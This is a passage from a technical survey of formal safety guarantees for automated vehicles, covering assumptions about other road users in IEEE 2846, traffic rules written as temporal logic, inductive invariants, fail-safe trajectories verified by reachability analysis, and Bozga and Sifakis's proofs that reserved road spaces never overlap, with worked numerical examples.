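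Lane changes involve the same trade-off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that nobody will ever slow down to let a vehicle in, because it is over-cautious. A vehicle that assumed this would need a gap so large that no other driver has to react, so in dense traffic it would wait indefinitely and block the road.

They argue that regulators should set these values, since the values determine what every driver may expect of the others. They would allow different values for human and automated drivers, and for wet or icy roads. Regulators have set very few, and in a January 2022 presentation the engineering association IEEE (2022) cited only two. A German rule lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

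### What IEEE 2846 requires

The presentation introduced IEEE 2846, a standard that IEEE published in April 2022. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider. When the ego vehicle follows another road user, they must consider a limit on how hard that road user brakes. When it drives alongside one, the draft's list includes limits on sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. At a junction with a blocked view, the list includes limits for people and vehicles that may be hidden there.

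The draft gives these limits as symbols, such as a maximum deceleration β, without setting their values. The values have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition allows a wide range of values. The association's review of earlier research found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing illegally at junctions, and a top running speed of 12.4 m/s, which is close to that of the fastest sprinters in the world. A car that assumed anyone on the pavement could run at that top speed would barely move.

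A separate guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose the values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate them (IEEE, 2024). Researchers have also tried to estimate them from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits for four of the standard's scenarios, but leaves hidden road users, junctions and motorways to later work.

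The first amendment, 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that formal publication would follow in the summer. The working group has eight voting members, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox and NVIDIA. Regulators attend occasionally as observers. So the industry decides which assumptions to consider, and each developer then largely picks its own numbers, which differs considerably from what the RSS paper proposed. Compliance is also a modest achievement because, according to IEEE's scope statement, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

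### Traffic rules as formulas

Other drivers also expect the ego vehicle to obey traffic law, so a contract may have to include traffic rules. Researchers often write these in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two are enough for a simple red-light rule: □ means "always", and N means "in the next cycle". Bozga and Sifakis's version, for a vehicle with speed v at distance d from a light on its road, amounts to

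□ (the light is red and B(v) ≤ d ⟹ N B(v) ≤ d).

Whenever the light is red and the vehicle can stop before it, the vehicle must still be able to do so one cycle later. Suppose a car approaches at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the light turns red when the car is 30 metres away, the rule applies then and in every later cycle while the light stays red. The car may hold its speed briefly, but it can be going at most 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the light and 5 m/s at 2.5 metres, and it must stop by the time it reaches the light.

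If the light turns red when the car is only 20 metres away, the condition before the arrow is false, so the rule requires nothing and the car may drive through. This exception is reasonable for a car that cannot stop, and necessary because the lights in this model have no amber phase. The same exception would cover a car that turned into a short road too fast to stop. Bozga and Sifakis rule this out for cars that obey the speed limit, by assuming that every road leading to a junction is long enough for a car travelling at that road's speed limit to stop.

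The formula has the same form as the vehicle contract, with the light marking the end of the free space, so the same monitor can enforce it. The formula alone does not make the junction safe, because a car that legally passed its light may still be crossing when the other side gets a green light. Bozga and Sifakis's correctness proof covers their rules for stop signs, merging, following and speed limits, but omits this one because it needs further assumptions about how the lights work and how crossing vehicles behave.

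*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) enforces Chinese traffic law on the outputs of a planner that it treats as a black box. The law forbids vehicles to pass a red light, except to turn right without hindering others. If a car that is not turning right is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction at a red light, *REDriver*'s formula requires its speed to be below 0.5 m/s at some point in the next 3 seconds. The law is vague, so the formula adds the 2 metres and 3 seconds, but these change the law's meaning. A car that reaches the line at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² satisfies the formula because it stops after 2 seconds, but it stops 10 metres into the junction, having passed the red light.

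The logic also has no way to express obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that "always" describes what happens, whereas a law describes what ought to happen, and drivers sometimes break laws. If "the car always stops at red" is a premise and the car has just slid over the line, the premise contradicts the facts and any conclusion follows. A monitor needs a rule for what to do next. Deontic logic can express such follow-up duties, and RSS achieves something similar by specifying what each car must do once a distance has become unsafe.

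### Worst-case and probabilistic contracts

The contracts so far are worst-case contracts. The guarantee must hold for everything other road users might do within the stated limits, however unlikely, and it covers nothing outside them. If a contract assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², the guarantee covers braking at 9.9 m/s² but not at 10.1 m/s².

*Counterexample‑Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving* (DeCastro, Liebenwein et al., 2018) uses probabilistic models of traffic instead. The method searches a driving scenario for a counterexample, which is traffic behaviour that leads to a collision. It treats the counterexample as an obstacle and computes the set of movements that would still let the ego vehicle avoid it and reach its goal. This set gives a contract, and the method then searches for the next counterexample. In a scenario with several interacting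 cars, the resulting contracts separated safe from unsafe behaviour. The paper also uses the contracts to study how relaxing a traffic rule affects safety.

This approach can account for how other drivers react to the ego vehicle and for some dangers being much more likely than others, so it need not leave a huge gap for an event that almost never happens. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the traffic model is and how thorough the search for counterexamples is. A regulator can read and dispute a limit of 10 m/s², but would find it much harder to judge a statistical model of how people drive. The two kinds of contract differ less in practice than in theory, since a limit based on a "measurable rate of occurrence" already depends on a probability.

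The chance of a failure also grows over a journey. If a contract allows a failure with probability ε in each cycle, the chance of a failure within n cycles can be as high as nε. At ten cycles per second there are 36,000 in an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance per cycle could mean a 3.6 per cent chance per hour. Meeting the RSS paper's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would, by this calculation, require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A worst-case contract allows no failures in any cycle, so the chance of failure does not accumulate while its assumptions hold.

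## Inductive invariants and the rule of always being able to stop

A vehicle contract covers one cycle. To extend it to a whole journey, engineers need a property that is true when the vehicle sets off and that every cycle preserves. The property must be stronger than "the vehicle has not hit anything yet", because avoiding collisions so far does not guarantee avoiding one in the next cycle.

### When a positive gap is already too short

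Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s². The gap is positive, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully and immediately, it hits the wall about half a second later at 62 km/h. Stopping in time would take 20 m/s², twice the deceleration of very strong braking. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the gap stays positive for five more cycles under full braking, and the car hits the wall during the sixth.

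An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system reaches. An inductive invariant holds at the start, and the property and the contracts alone are enough to prove that each cycle preserves it. "The gap is positive" can be an invariant without being inductive. A car with a good monitor always has a positive gap and never gets within 10 metres of a wall at 20 m/s. But a proof that assumes only a positive gap must also cover that state, where the gap is still positive but soon won't be. The usual remedy is to strengthen the property until it excludes such states.

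Roboticists call the car's situation an inevitable collision state, meaning that every trajectory from it eventually ends in a collision. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, cite a 2003 paper by Fraichard and Asama for the term. For a car facing a wall at distance d, the inevitable collision states are those with d < B(v).

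If the obstacle is narrower than the road, the car may be able to escape some of these states by steering around it. Pek and Althoff estimate the time for a swerve of width w at lateral acceleration a as √(2w/a) plus the steering delay. With their values of 3.5 metres, 8 m/s² and 0.3 seconds, the swerve takes 1.24 seconds, or about 25 metres at 20 m/s. Stopping from the same speed takes 46 metres, with the same delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s². Below about 34 km/h, stopping takes less distance than swerving. A monitor that relies on swerving must also check that the lane next to the car is free.

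### Proving that the car never hits the wall

The stronger property is that the gap is at least the braking distance, d ≥ B(v). It implies that the car has not driven into the wall, since B(v) is never negative. The proof has three steps:

1. **Base case.** The car starts at a standstill in front of the wall. Its braking distance is zero, so d ≥ B(v).
2. **One cycle.** Assume that d ≥ B(v) when the cycle begins. The monitor works out the distance s that the car would cover under the planner's command and its speed v′ at the end. If s + B(v′) ≤ d, the monitor accepts the command, and the new gap d − s is at least B(v′). Otherwise the car brakes at b, which keeps s + B(v′) equal to B(v), as in the vehicle contract. This is at most d by assumption, so the new gap is again at least B(v′).
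3. **Conclusion.** By induction, d ≥ B(v) at the end of every cycle, however many there are. The car never reverses, so the gap cannot be smaller in the middle of a cycle than at its end.

When the monitor rejects a command, the assumption from the previous cycle ensures that braking will still stop the car in time. The same argument fails for "the gap is positive" because a positive gap may be too short to stop in. The proof allows the car to stop with its bumper touching the wall, so a designer would add a little distance to d.

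### The cost of acting once per cycle

The monitor in this proof looks one cycle ahead, like the Simplex decision module, and knows the planner's command in advance. If it knows only that the acceleration never exceeds A, it has to allow for the worst case and can leave the planner in control only when

d ≥ B(v) + (1 + A/b)(vΔt + ½AΔt²).

The second bracket is the distance the car covers in one cycle of full acceleration. Multiplying it by A/b gives the extra braking distance needed because the car ends the cycle at a higher speed. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the margin on top of B(v) is 2.8 metres for a 0.1-second cycle, 14 metres for a 0.5-second cycle and 29 metres for a 1-second cycle. A monitor with a longer cycle therefore has to keep the car much further from obstacles.

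The margin belongs in the condition for leaving the planner in control, but the invariant is just d ≥ B(v). A car with exactly the full margin can use all of it in one cycle of hard acceleration. Its gap is then exactly B(v′), and it must brake in the next cycle. This state satisfies the invariant but would violate one that included the margin.

### From a formula to a stored manoeuvre

For one car and a wall, a single inequality describes every state with a way out. In traffic, the answer depends on the shape of the road and on the position, speed and direction of everyone nearby. Control theorists call a set of states control-invariant if it offers a way of staying inside it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as

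for every state x in the set, some permitted command u makes the next state f(x, u) also lie in the set.

The largest such set without collisions consists of all states from which a collision can still be avoided. Finding it requires heavy computation when the state has many variables. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* computes it for a pendulum balanced upright, whose state has only two variables, angle and rotation speed. The calculation used a grid of 101 by 201 points and took about a minute on a laptop. For two cars with four variables each, a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁶ points.

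A planner can show that the vehicle's present state is safe by verifying a single manoeuvre, without computing the whole set of safe states. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a planner that always maintains an emergency manoeuvre for stopping the vehicle without a collision. Pek and Althoff call this fallback manoeuvre a fail-safe trajectory. It has to end in an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. Such states include standing still in a suitable place and following another car at a distance that allows for that car's emergency braking.

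A complete plan then consists of the first part of the planner's trajectory, followed by a fallback manoeuvre that branches off from it. The monitor accepts a new plan only if it can verify both parts. If it cannot, the vehicle continues with the plan it already has, including the old fallback. Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the vehicle always has something safe to do:

1. **Base case.** The vehicle is at a standstill. If the monitor cannot verify the first plan, the vehicle stays where it is.
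2. **One cycle.** Assume that the vehicle is carrying out a verified plan. If the monitor verifies the next plan, the vehicle switches to it. If not, the vehicle continues the old plan, which is safe to its end and leaves the vehicle in a state where it can remain safe.
3. **Conclusion.** In every cycle the vehicle has a verified plan, so it never depends on the planner finding a good one in time.

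The proof depends on a fallback verified in an earlier cycle still being safe when the vehicle needs it. This holds if other road users have stayed within the movements that the monitor allowed for when it checked the fallback, and if the fallback ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. A cyclist hidden behind a lorry during the check can violate the first condition, unless the monitor also allowed for hidden road users. Pek and Althoff assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

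How much freedom the planner has depends on where the fallback branches off from its trajectory. Pek and Althoff put this point as late as possible, at the last moment when the vehicle can still leave the trajectory and reach safety. They call the time until then the time-to-react. As long as the monitor keeps verifying new plans, the branching point keeps moving ahead and the vehicle never reaches it. If the vehicle does start its fallback, it can return to normal driving as soon as the monitor verifies another plan, and this return is safe for the same reason as any other change of plan. If it receives no acceptable plan, it remains stationary.

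### Predicting everything other road users may legally do

A fallback manoeuvre is only as reliable as the prediction used to check it. A planner usually plans around the most likely movement of each road user, because planning for every possibility would make the vehicle extremely cautious. The fallback must also cover unlikely movements. Online verification, developed by Althoff and his co-workers, therefore checks the fallback against sets of possible movements instead of single predicted paths.

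For each short time interval, the software computes every place each road user could occupy. It starts from the road user's measured position and speed, allows for measurement error, applies limits on speed and acceleration, and excludes movements that traffic law forbids. The monitor then checks whether the space the ego vehicle would occupy in each interval overlaps with any of these places. If it never does, no movement within these limits can lead to a collision. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this kind of check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

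The sets grow quickly. Pek and Althoff let other vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and drive at up to 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). A car travelling at 10 m/s could be anywhere along a stretch of about 5 metres after one second and about 30 metres after three, not counting the car's length. A monitor that required the planner's entire trajectory to avoid such sets would reject most plans in busy traffic, so only the short first part and the fallback have to avoid them. The rest of the trajectory can rely on the likely behaviour of other vehicles, because the monitor will check that part before the vehicle reaches it.

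Exact sets are too slow to compute, so the software uses simplified models of how cars and people move. These models allow every movement a real road user could make, plus some impossible ones. The resulting sets are too large, so the monitor may reject a safe plan, but the extra size never causes it to approve an unsafe one. However, the limits that engineers choose for the models can make the sets too small. Pek and Althoff's experiments capped pedestrians at 2 m/s, less than half the top speed in IEEE's review for people crossing illegally. Someone running across the road could leave the predicted set, and the proof would then no longer apply.

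Restricting the sets to legal movements also determines who bears which risk. When the ego vehicle brakes in its own lane, the check ignores vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. Without this exclusion, a car in a queue could hardly ever verify a stop. Like RSS, the method therefore guarantees only that the vehicle will not cause a collision. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules that they may break, but their own guarantee has a similar gap, because their prediction tool can extend the sets for a road user only after that road user has been observed breaking a rule.

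### From test drives to later designs

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one experiment, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side, and put a foam car in its lane. The planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car. After seven seconds, at the last moment when the BMW could still stop in time, the fallback took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car.

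In another drive, the car was travelling at 12.6 m/s when a vehicle simulated in its software cut in and braked hard, and the fallback swerved onto the shoulder. The fallback also steered around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. These tests show that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories, but they provide little evidence about whether its sensors would have tracked real people well enough.

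To find out how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four human-driven trips along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019. They then ran the monitor on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the planner's proposal. They analysed the drive with the most interventions in detail. The monitor rejected 101 of 6,157 proposals, or 1.64 per cent.

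| Reason for the rejection | Number | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

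The 54 unjustified rejections amount to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest run of them lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent. The rejection rate is low for a check that allows for every legal movement, although unexpected braking could still surprise a driver behind. The solver failures also show that the search for a new fallback can fail without endangering anyone, because the vehicle still has its previous fallback. But the monitor never controlled the car, so the study doesn't show how the planner and the monitor's interventions would affect each other over a longer drive.

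In 2020 Pek, Althoff and two co-workers published a study of the approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *The accident preventers* (2020), an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, describes the study's design. The researchers built a virtual test environment from data that an autonomous vehicle had collected in Munich. The software computed the movements of other road users over the next three to six seconds and allowed only routes with an emergency manoeuvre. Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents in the simulations and brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies, with no loss of driving performance.

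According to the announcement, the software evaluates sensor data every millisecond. A full check takes longer in Pek and Althoff's implementation, averaging 20 milliseconds for the prediction and 16 for the fallback. This is still fast enough for a planner that produces ten or twenty trajectories a second. The simulations were a reasonable test of whether the software ran correctly and let the vehicle make progress, but they could not test whether real road users stay within the limits, since the guarantee assumes they do.

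Later designs still require a fallback for every plan, but a different part of the system supplies it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies this rule to driving software that chooses among separate behaviour components. Each component must deliver both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case sets. As with certified control, the software that proposes an action must show that the action is safe.

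Running such a check on the small processors used for safety functions remains difficult. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) ran a supervisor on an 800 MHz automotive processor, with a time limit to catch late plans. Checking a trajectory against limits on acceleration, curvature and similar quantities took about 1.1 milliseconds, with very little variation. They left out the collision check with reachable sets because the processor was too slow for it, and they had not finished the fallback. The test car in Munich had a desktop processor with 64 gigabytes of memory.

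### Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

A control barrier function replaces the stored manoeuvre with a formula that engineers work out in advance. The formula assigns a number h to each state, with h ≥ 0 inside the safe set, and a filter allows only commands that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α. The closer the vehicle is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all. For the car and the wall, h = d − B(v) works, and the condition becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1), where a is the acceleration. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows no acceleration at a gap of 60 metres, requires braking at 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres and requires full braking at 40 metres. The monitor in the three-step proof would not intervene until about 43 metres, so the barrier function intervenes earlier but gives a smoother ride. Wabersich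 and colleagues point out that finding such a function is the main difficulty, especially when brakes and steering have limits. The basic theory assumes continuous control, so a filter that runs once per cycle needs an additional margin.

A predictive safety filter is closer to online verification, because it searches for a new backup plan in every cycle. It looks for commands that keep the vehicle within the safety limits for N steps and bring it into a control-invariant set at the end, and it picks the sequence whose first command differs least from the planner's. The induction is similar. If a sequence existed in the last cycle, the filter can drop its first command and add one at the end that keeps the vehicle in the final set, so a sequence also exists in this cycle. Unlike Pek and Althoff's monitor, which accepts a plan or falls back on the old one, the filter can modify the planner's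 command. In its basic form it assumes fixed limits and an exact model of the vehicle, so it needs something like set-based prediction to handle traffic. Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on the pendulum. With a horizon of 20 steps, the predictive filter changed the commands less than any other practical method, but with two steps it changed them the most, because it could find backup plans from far fewer states.

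### Why a fixed horizon proves less

Some monitors check only that nothing will go wrong within the next few seconds. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 31 metres away, and the monitor checks two seconds ahead. Braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 30 metres in that time, so the manoeuvre passes. But the car is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 34 km/h. Repeating the check in every cycle does not help, because by the time the wall comes within the two-second horizon, the collision is already inevitable.

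The monitor never calculates more than a few seconds ahead, but the invariant covers all future time because the monitor checks that the fallback ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain. A car that has stopped in front of a wall can stay there, so the monitor doesn't need to simulate the next hour. The monitor's horizon must be long enough for the vehicle to reach such a state.

That length depends on how hard the fallback brakes. From 20 m/s, a stop takes 2.5 seconds at 8 m/s² and 5 seconds at 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and the number of plans the monitor rejects. Gentler braking is more comfortable on the rare occasions when the vehicle uses the fallback, but it requires a longer prediction. The sets of possible positions are then larger, so the monitor rejects more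 plans. Harder braking would reduce these rejections, provided that the road offers enough grip.

Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined both kinds of guarantee to monitor a neural network driving a simulated racing car. One monitor checks a set of conditions. The researchers proved in advance, with a theorem prover, that a car meeting these conditions in every cycle can always reach its next waypoint within the permitted range of speeds. The other monitor computes where the car could be within a fixed horizon and checks for overlap with obstacles or the edge of the track.

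Because small disturbances often violated the long-term conditions, the researchers let the network keep driving as long as the short-term check passed. This reduces unnecessary interventions but gives up the inductive guarantee. The proved conditions do not cover the edge of the track, so the car is protected from running off it only as far as the horizon. Once the short-term check fails, the car has to steer back to a safe state that the software found by sampling. Lin and colleagues argue that a larger sample is more likely to include such a state, but this does not prove that one is always available.

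*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses the two guarantees for different jobs. A large language model ranks driving actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The software then computes which positions the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out each action and avoiding other traffic. If no positions are left at some point within the horizon, it rejects the action. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to drive faster, suggested two moves into the right-hand lane, and the software rejected both because they led to collisions. Its third suggestion, slowing down in lane, passed for the full 2.5 seconds even against worst-case traffic. When the check also included traffic rules, the software chose a fail-safe stop instead, because the car was going too fast to keep a legal distance without braking abruptly.

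This check differs from the one on a fallback because the software, to save time, slightly overestimates where the ego vehicle can go. Overestimating where other road users can go is cautious, but doing the same for the ego vehicle is optimistic. An empty set therefore proves that the action can't be carried out safely, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that a safe, drivable trajectory exists. For this reason, *SanDRA* computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel, which have to end in an invariably safe state. On a motorway, that can mean handing over to a cruise controller that researchers have already proved correct.

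## Reserved road space: proving that allocations never overlap

A fallback manoeuvre protects one vehicle, under assumptions about everyone else on the road. If every vehicle keeps to a contract, a single proof can cover all of them. One such contract divides the road into reserved spaces, one for each vehicle. If no two reserved spaces overlap and every vehicle stays inside its own, no two vehicles can collide.

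Bozga and Sifakis proved that allocations never overlap for any number of vehicles on a road map made of segments and junctions. Each vehicle follows a known route, and a central coordinator knows every vehicle's position, speed and route. At the start of a cycle, the coordinator gives each vehicle its free space f. The vehicle drives within that space for Δt seconds and reports its new position and speed. The coordinator then works out the free spaces for the next cycle.

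### The coordinator's contract

The contract for one cycle described earlier applies to the vehicle. The coordinator has its own contract, in which δ is the distance a vehicle has just covered, so f − δ is what remains of its old space.

- **Vehicle:** assuming B(v) ≤ f, guarantee δ′ + B(v′) ≤ f.
- **Coordinator:** assuming that every vehicle has moved forward within its space (0 ≤ δ ≤ f) and that the remaining spaces do not cross, guarantee that the new spaces do not cross either and that each is at least as long as what remained, f′ ≥ f − δ.

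Speeds and distances must also never be negative. Two free spaces cross if they share a stretch of road or if both extend into the same junction. Two vehicles can therefore never hold space in the same junction at once, even if their paths through it would not meet.

The coordinator can always satisfy its contract by giving each vehicle exactly the road space it has left. If the coordinator did this in every cycle, all the vehicles would use up their space and stop.

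### Proving that free spaces never overlap

Theorem 1 in the paper establishes the inductive invariant that, at the start of every cycle, each vehicle can stop within its free space and no two free spaces cross.

The proof uses Hoare triples, a notation from program verification. The triple {φ} P {ψ} means that if the condition φ holds before program P runs, the condition ψ holds when P finishes. Deriving a triple from P's contract requires checking that φ implies the contract's assumption, and that φ together with the contract's guarantee implies ψ.

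A cycle consists of two programs. First all the vehicles drive at the same time, and then the coordinator runs. The proof needs one condition for the start of the cycle and one for the moment between the two programs:

- **Start:** for every vehicle, v ≥ 0 and B(v) ≤ f, and the spaces of length f do not cross.
- **Middle:** for every vehicle, v ≥ 0, δ ≥ 0 and δ + B(v) ≤ f, and the remaining spaces of length f − δ do not cross.

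The two triples are then

{Start} all vehicles {Middle} and {Middle} coordinator {Start}.

1. **The vehicles.** Start contains the assumption of every vehicle's contract, so every vehicle delivers its guarantee, which is the inequality in Middle. Each vehicle has only moved forward within its own space, so the remaining space is a part of the old one. The old spaces did not cross, so parts of them do not cross either.
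2. **The coordinator.** Braking distances are never negative, so δ + B(v) ≤ f implies δ ≤ f, and the coordinator's assumption holds. Its guarantee gives f′ ≥ f − δ, and Middle gives f − δ ≥ B(v). Together they give B(v) ≤ f′, so every vehicle can stop within its new space. The new spaces do not cross because the coordinator guarantees it directly.
3. **Conclusion.** The cycle ends in the condition it started from. If Start holds once, for example because all the vehicles are standing on separate pieces of road, it holds at the beginning of every later cycle.

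The guarantee also holds in the middle of a cycle, because a vehicle that never reverses and covers at most f metres stays inside its space. The argument is the same for any number of vehicles. However, it treats each vehicle as a point on its route, so a real coordinator would have to subtract the length of the vehicle ahead.

Keeping the spaces separate takes a lot of road. A vehicle's free space can extend at most to the current position of the vehicle ahead, as if that vehicle might stop on the spot. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² must therefore stay at least 75 metres behind the vehicle ahead. This is the "no limit" assumption from the table of following distances, without the response time. In return, the proof does not require a value for how hard other vehicles can brake.

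### Driving until the space runs out

Bozga and Sifakis also prove that the speed policy described earlier, which picks the fastest action the contract allows, always satisfies the contract. They divide all safe combinations of speed and free space into regions, one for each action, and check each region separately.

With the paper's values of a one-second cycle, acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and braking of 3.4 m/s², a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 34.2 metres of free space to accelerate. Suppose it has 40 metres and the coordinator never extends its space again.

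| Cycle | Action | Distance covered | Speed at end | Distance needed to stop | Free space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate | 11.25 m | 12.5 m/s | 22.98 m | 28.75 m |
| 2 | Brake | 10.80 m | 9.1 m/s | 12.18 m | 17.95 m |
| 3 | Brake | 7.40 m | 5.7 m/s | 4.78 m | 10.55 m |
| 4 | Hold speed | 5.70 m | 5.7 m/s | 4.78 m | 4.85 m |
| 5 | Brake | 4.00 m | 2.3 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.85 m |
| 6 | Stop | 0.85 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

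The vehicle has to brake in the second cycle, because holding 12.5 m/s for another second would require 35.5 metres. By the fourth cycle, braking has left it slightly more room than it needs, so it holds its speed for a second before braking again. It stops at exactly 40 metres. At the end of every cycle, the distance needed to stop is no greater than the space left, as the invariant requires.

When the vehicle stops within a cycle, the policy as printed requires it to use all its remaining space first, which is a flaw. From 3 m/s with 4.2 metres free, the vehicle would have to cover 4.2 metres in one second while slowing to a standstill, which is impossible. The correctness proof does not expose this flaw because it covers only the contract's inequalities, which are satisfied when the vehicle travels exactly the free distance f. An easy repair that does not affect safety is to have the vehicle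 brake normally, stop after 1.3 metres and move up in a later cycle.

### How the coordinator extends the spaces

The coordinator also has to allocate new road without creating an overlap. For each vehicle it keeps a limit position, the point where the free space ends. In every cycle it moves the limit to the nearest of several bounds, which are set by the vehicle ahead, stop signs, merging points and speed limits. Bozga and Sifakis derive these bounds from traffic rules written as formulas. A limit must not jump past the end of the road segment it is on, because another road may merge there.

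The proof that this method keeps the coordinator's contract relies on three facts. First, a limit never moves backwards, so no vehicle loses space. Second, a limit never passes another vehicle's present position, so no vehicle receives road that another vehicle is already using. Third, two limits never move into the same junction or past the same merging point at the same time, because the rules always pick one vehicle. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and a fixed ranking of the entrances settles ties. At a merge, the vehicle on the priority road goes first, unless the other vehicle can no longer stop.

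The coordinator considers only the objects directly ahead on each route, so its computation grows slowly with the number of vehicles. The paper reports a prototype simulation with examples of 5 and 18 vehicles, which tests the software but not the assumptions.

### A pedestrian steps into the free space

The model contains vehicles and fixed equipment such as lights and signs, but no pedestrians. Suppose the vehicle in the table has finished its first cycle. It is driving at 12.5 m/s, has 28.75 metres of free space and needs 22.98 metres to stop. A pedestrian now steps onto the road 20 metres ahead.

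If the coordinator leaves the space as it is, the space is no longer free. If it cuts the space to 20 metres, it breaks its guarantee that f′ ≥ f − δ. The vehicle's assumption that B(v) ≤ f is then false too, so its contract requires nothing of it. Even if the vehicle braked fully at once, it would reach the pedestrian at 16 km/h. This would not contradict the theorem, because the theorem no longer applies to this road.

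If the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead instead, the vehicle can still stop. The coordinator also breaks its contract here, although nobody is in danger, so the contract is stricter than the proof requires. In the coordinator's step, the proof uses f′ ≥ f − δ only to conclude that f′ ≥ B(v). A contract that guaranteed just f′ ≥ B(v) would support the same theorem and let the coordinator take back any road the vehicle does not need for stopping.

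The stricter rule does have an advantage when messages get lost. A vehicle that receives no new space can keep using what remains of its old space, because the coordinator has not given it to another vehicle. If the coordinator could take space back, a vehicle that missed the message might drive into space now assigned to another vehicle. A system that reclaims space therefore has to wait for the vehicle's confirmation before reallocating that space.

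Neither version protects a pedestrian who steps out within the braking distance. To do so, the coordinator would have to keep free spaces away from places where people might step out, which requires assumptions about pedestrians like those in the prediction sets of online verification. A human driver who ignores the coordinator creates the same difficulty, because the vehicles' triple holds only if every vehicle keeps its contract.

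### Can the cycle be as long as the designer likes?

Bozga and Sifakis write that a long cycle may make vehicles slow to respond and jerky, but "will never compromise the safety of the system". This is true within the model, because a vehicle's space belongs to it alone for the whole cycle and the policy accounts for the cycle's length before choosing an action. With a five-second cycle, a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 64.7 metres of free space to hold its speed and 155.7 metres to accelerate. With 40 metres, it must brake. A longer cycle therefore wastes road but doesn't cause collisions between vehicles that keep their contracts.

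On a real road, the claim fails as soon as something enters the space during a cycle. Suppose a vehicle has 70 metres of free space and begins a five-second cycle at a steady 10 m/s, and a child runs out 30 metres ahead just afterwards. If the vehicle receives no new information until the cycle ends, it will hit the child at full speed after three seconds. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, it would start braking within 1 metre and stop after about 16. The length of the cycle affects how well the vehicle handles events outside the coordinator's control, which the theorem assumes do not occur.

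### Gridlock and the theorem on progress

Like the vehicle contract, Theorem 1 does not require progress. It holds even in a gridlocked roundabout, where the cars inside block each other's exits and the other vehicles wait to enter. No free spaces overlap, and because every vehicle is already stationary, each can stop within its own space.

To rule this out, Bozga and Sifakis add a condition to each contract. They choose a minimum free space f_min, large enough for a stationary vehicle to start moving safely.

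- **Vehicle:** if f ≥ f_min, then v′ > 0.
- **Coordinator:** if all vehicles are stationary, at least one new free space must satisfy f′ ≥ f_min.

Theorem 2 states that there is then always a vehicle with positive speed. To prove this, suppose all the vehicles are stationary at the end of a cycle. The coordinator must find at least f_min of free space for one of them, and that vehicle must move in the next cycle. Strictly, this shows only that traffic cannot stand still for more than a moment, since all the vehicles may briefly be stationary before one starts again.

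With the values in the worked example, the policy lets a stationary vehicle accelerate once it has 2.17 metres free, which is 1.25 metres for the cycle plus 0.92 metres to stop afterwards. The vehicle's condition as printed also covers moving vehicles, and the policy violates it when the vehicle at 3 m/s with 4.2 metres free stops despite having more than f_min. The theorem still holds because its proof uses the condition only for stationary vehicles.

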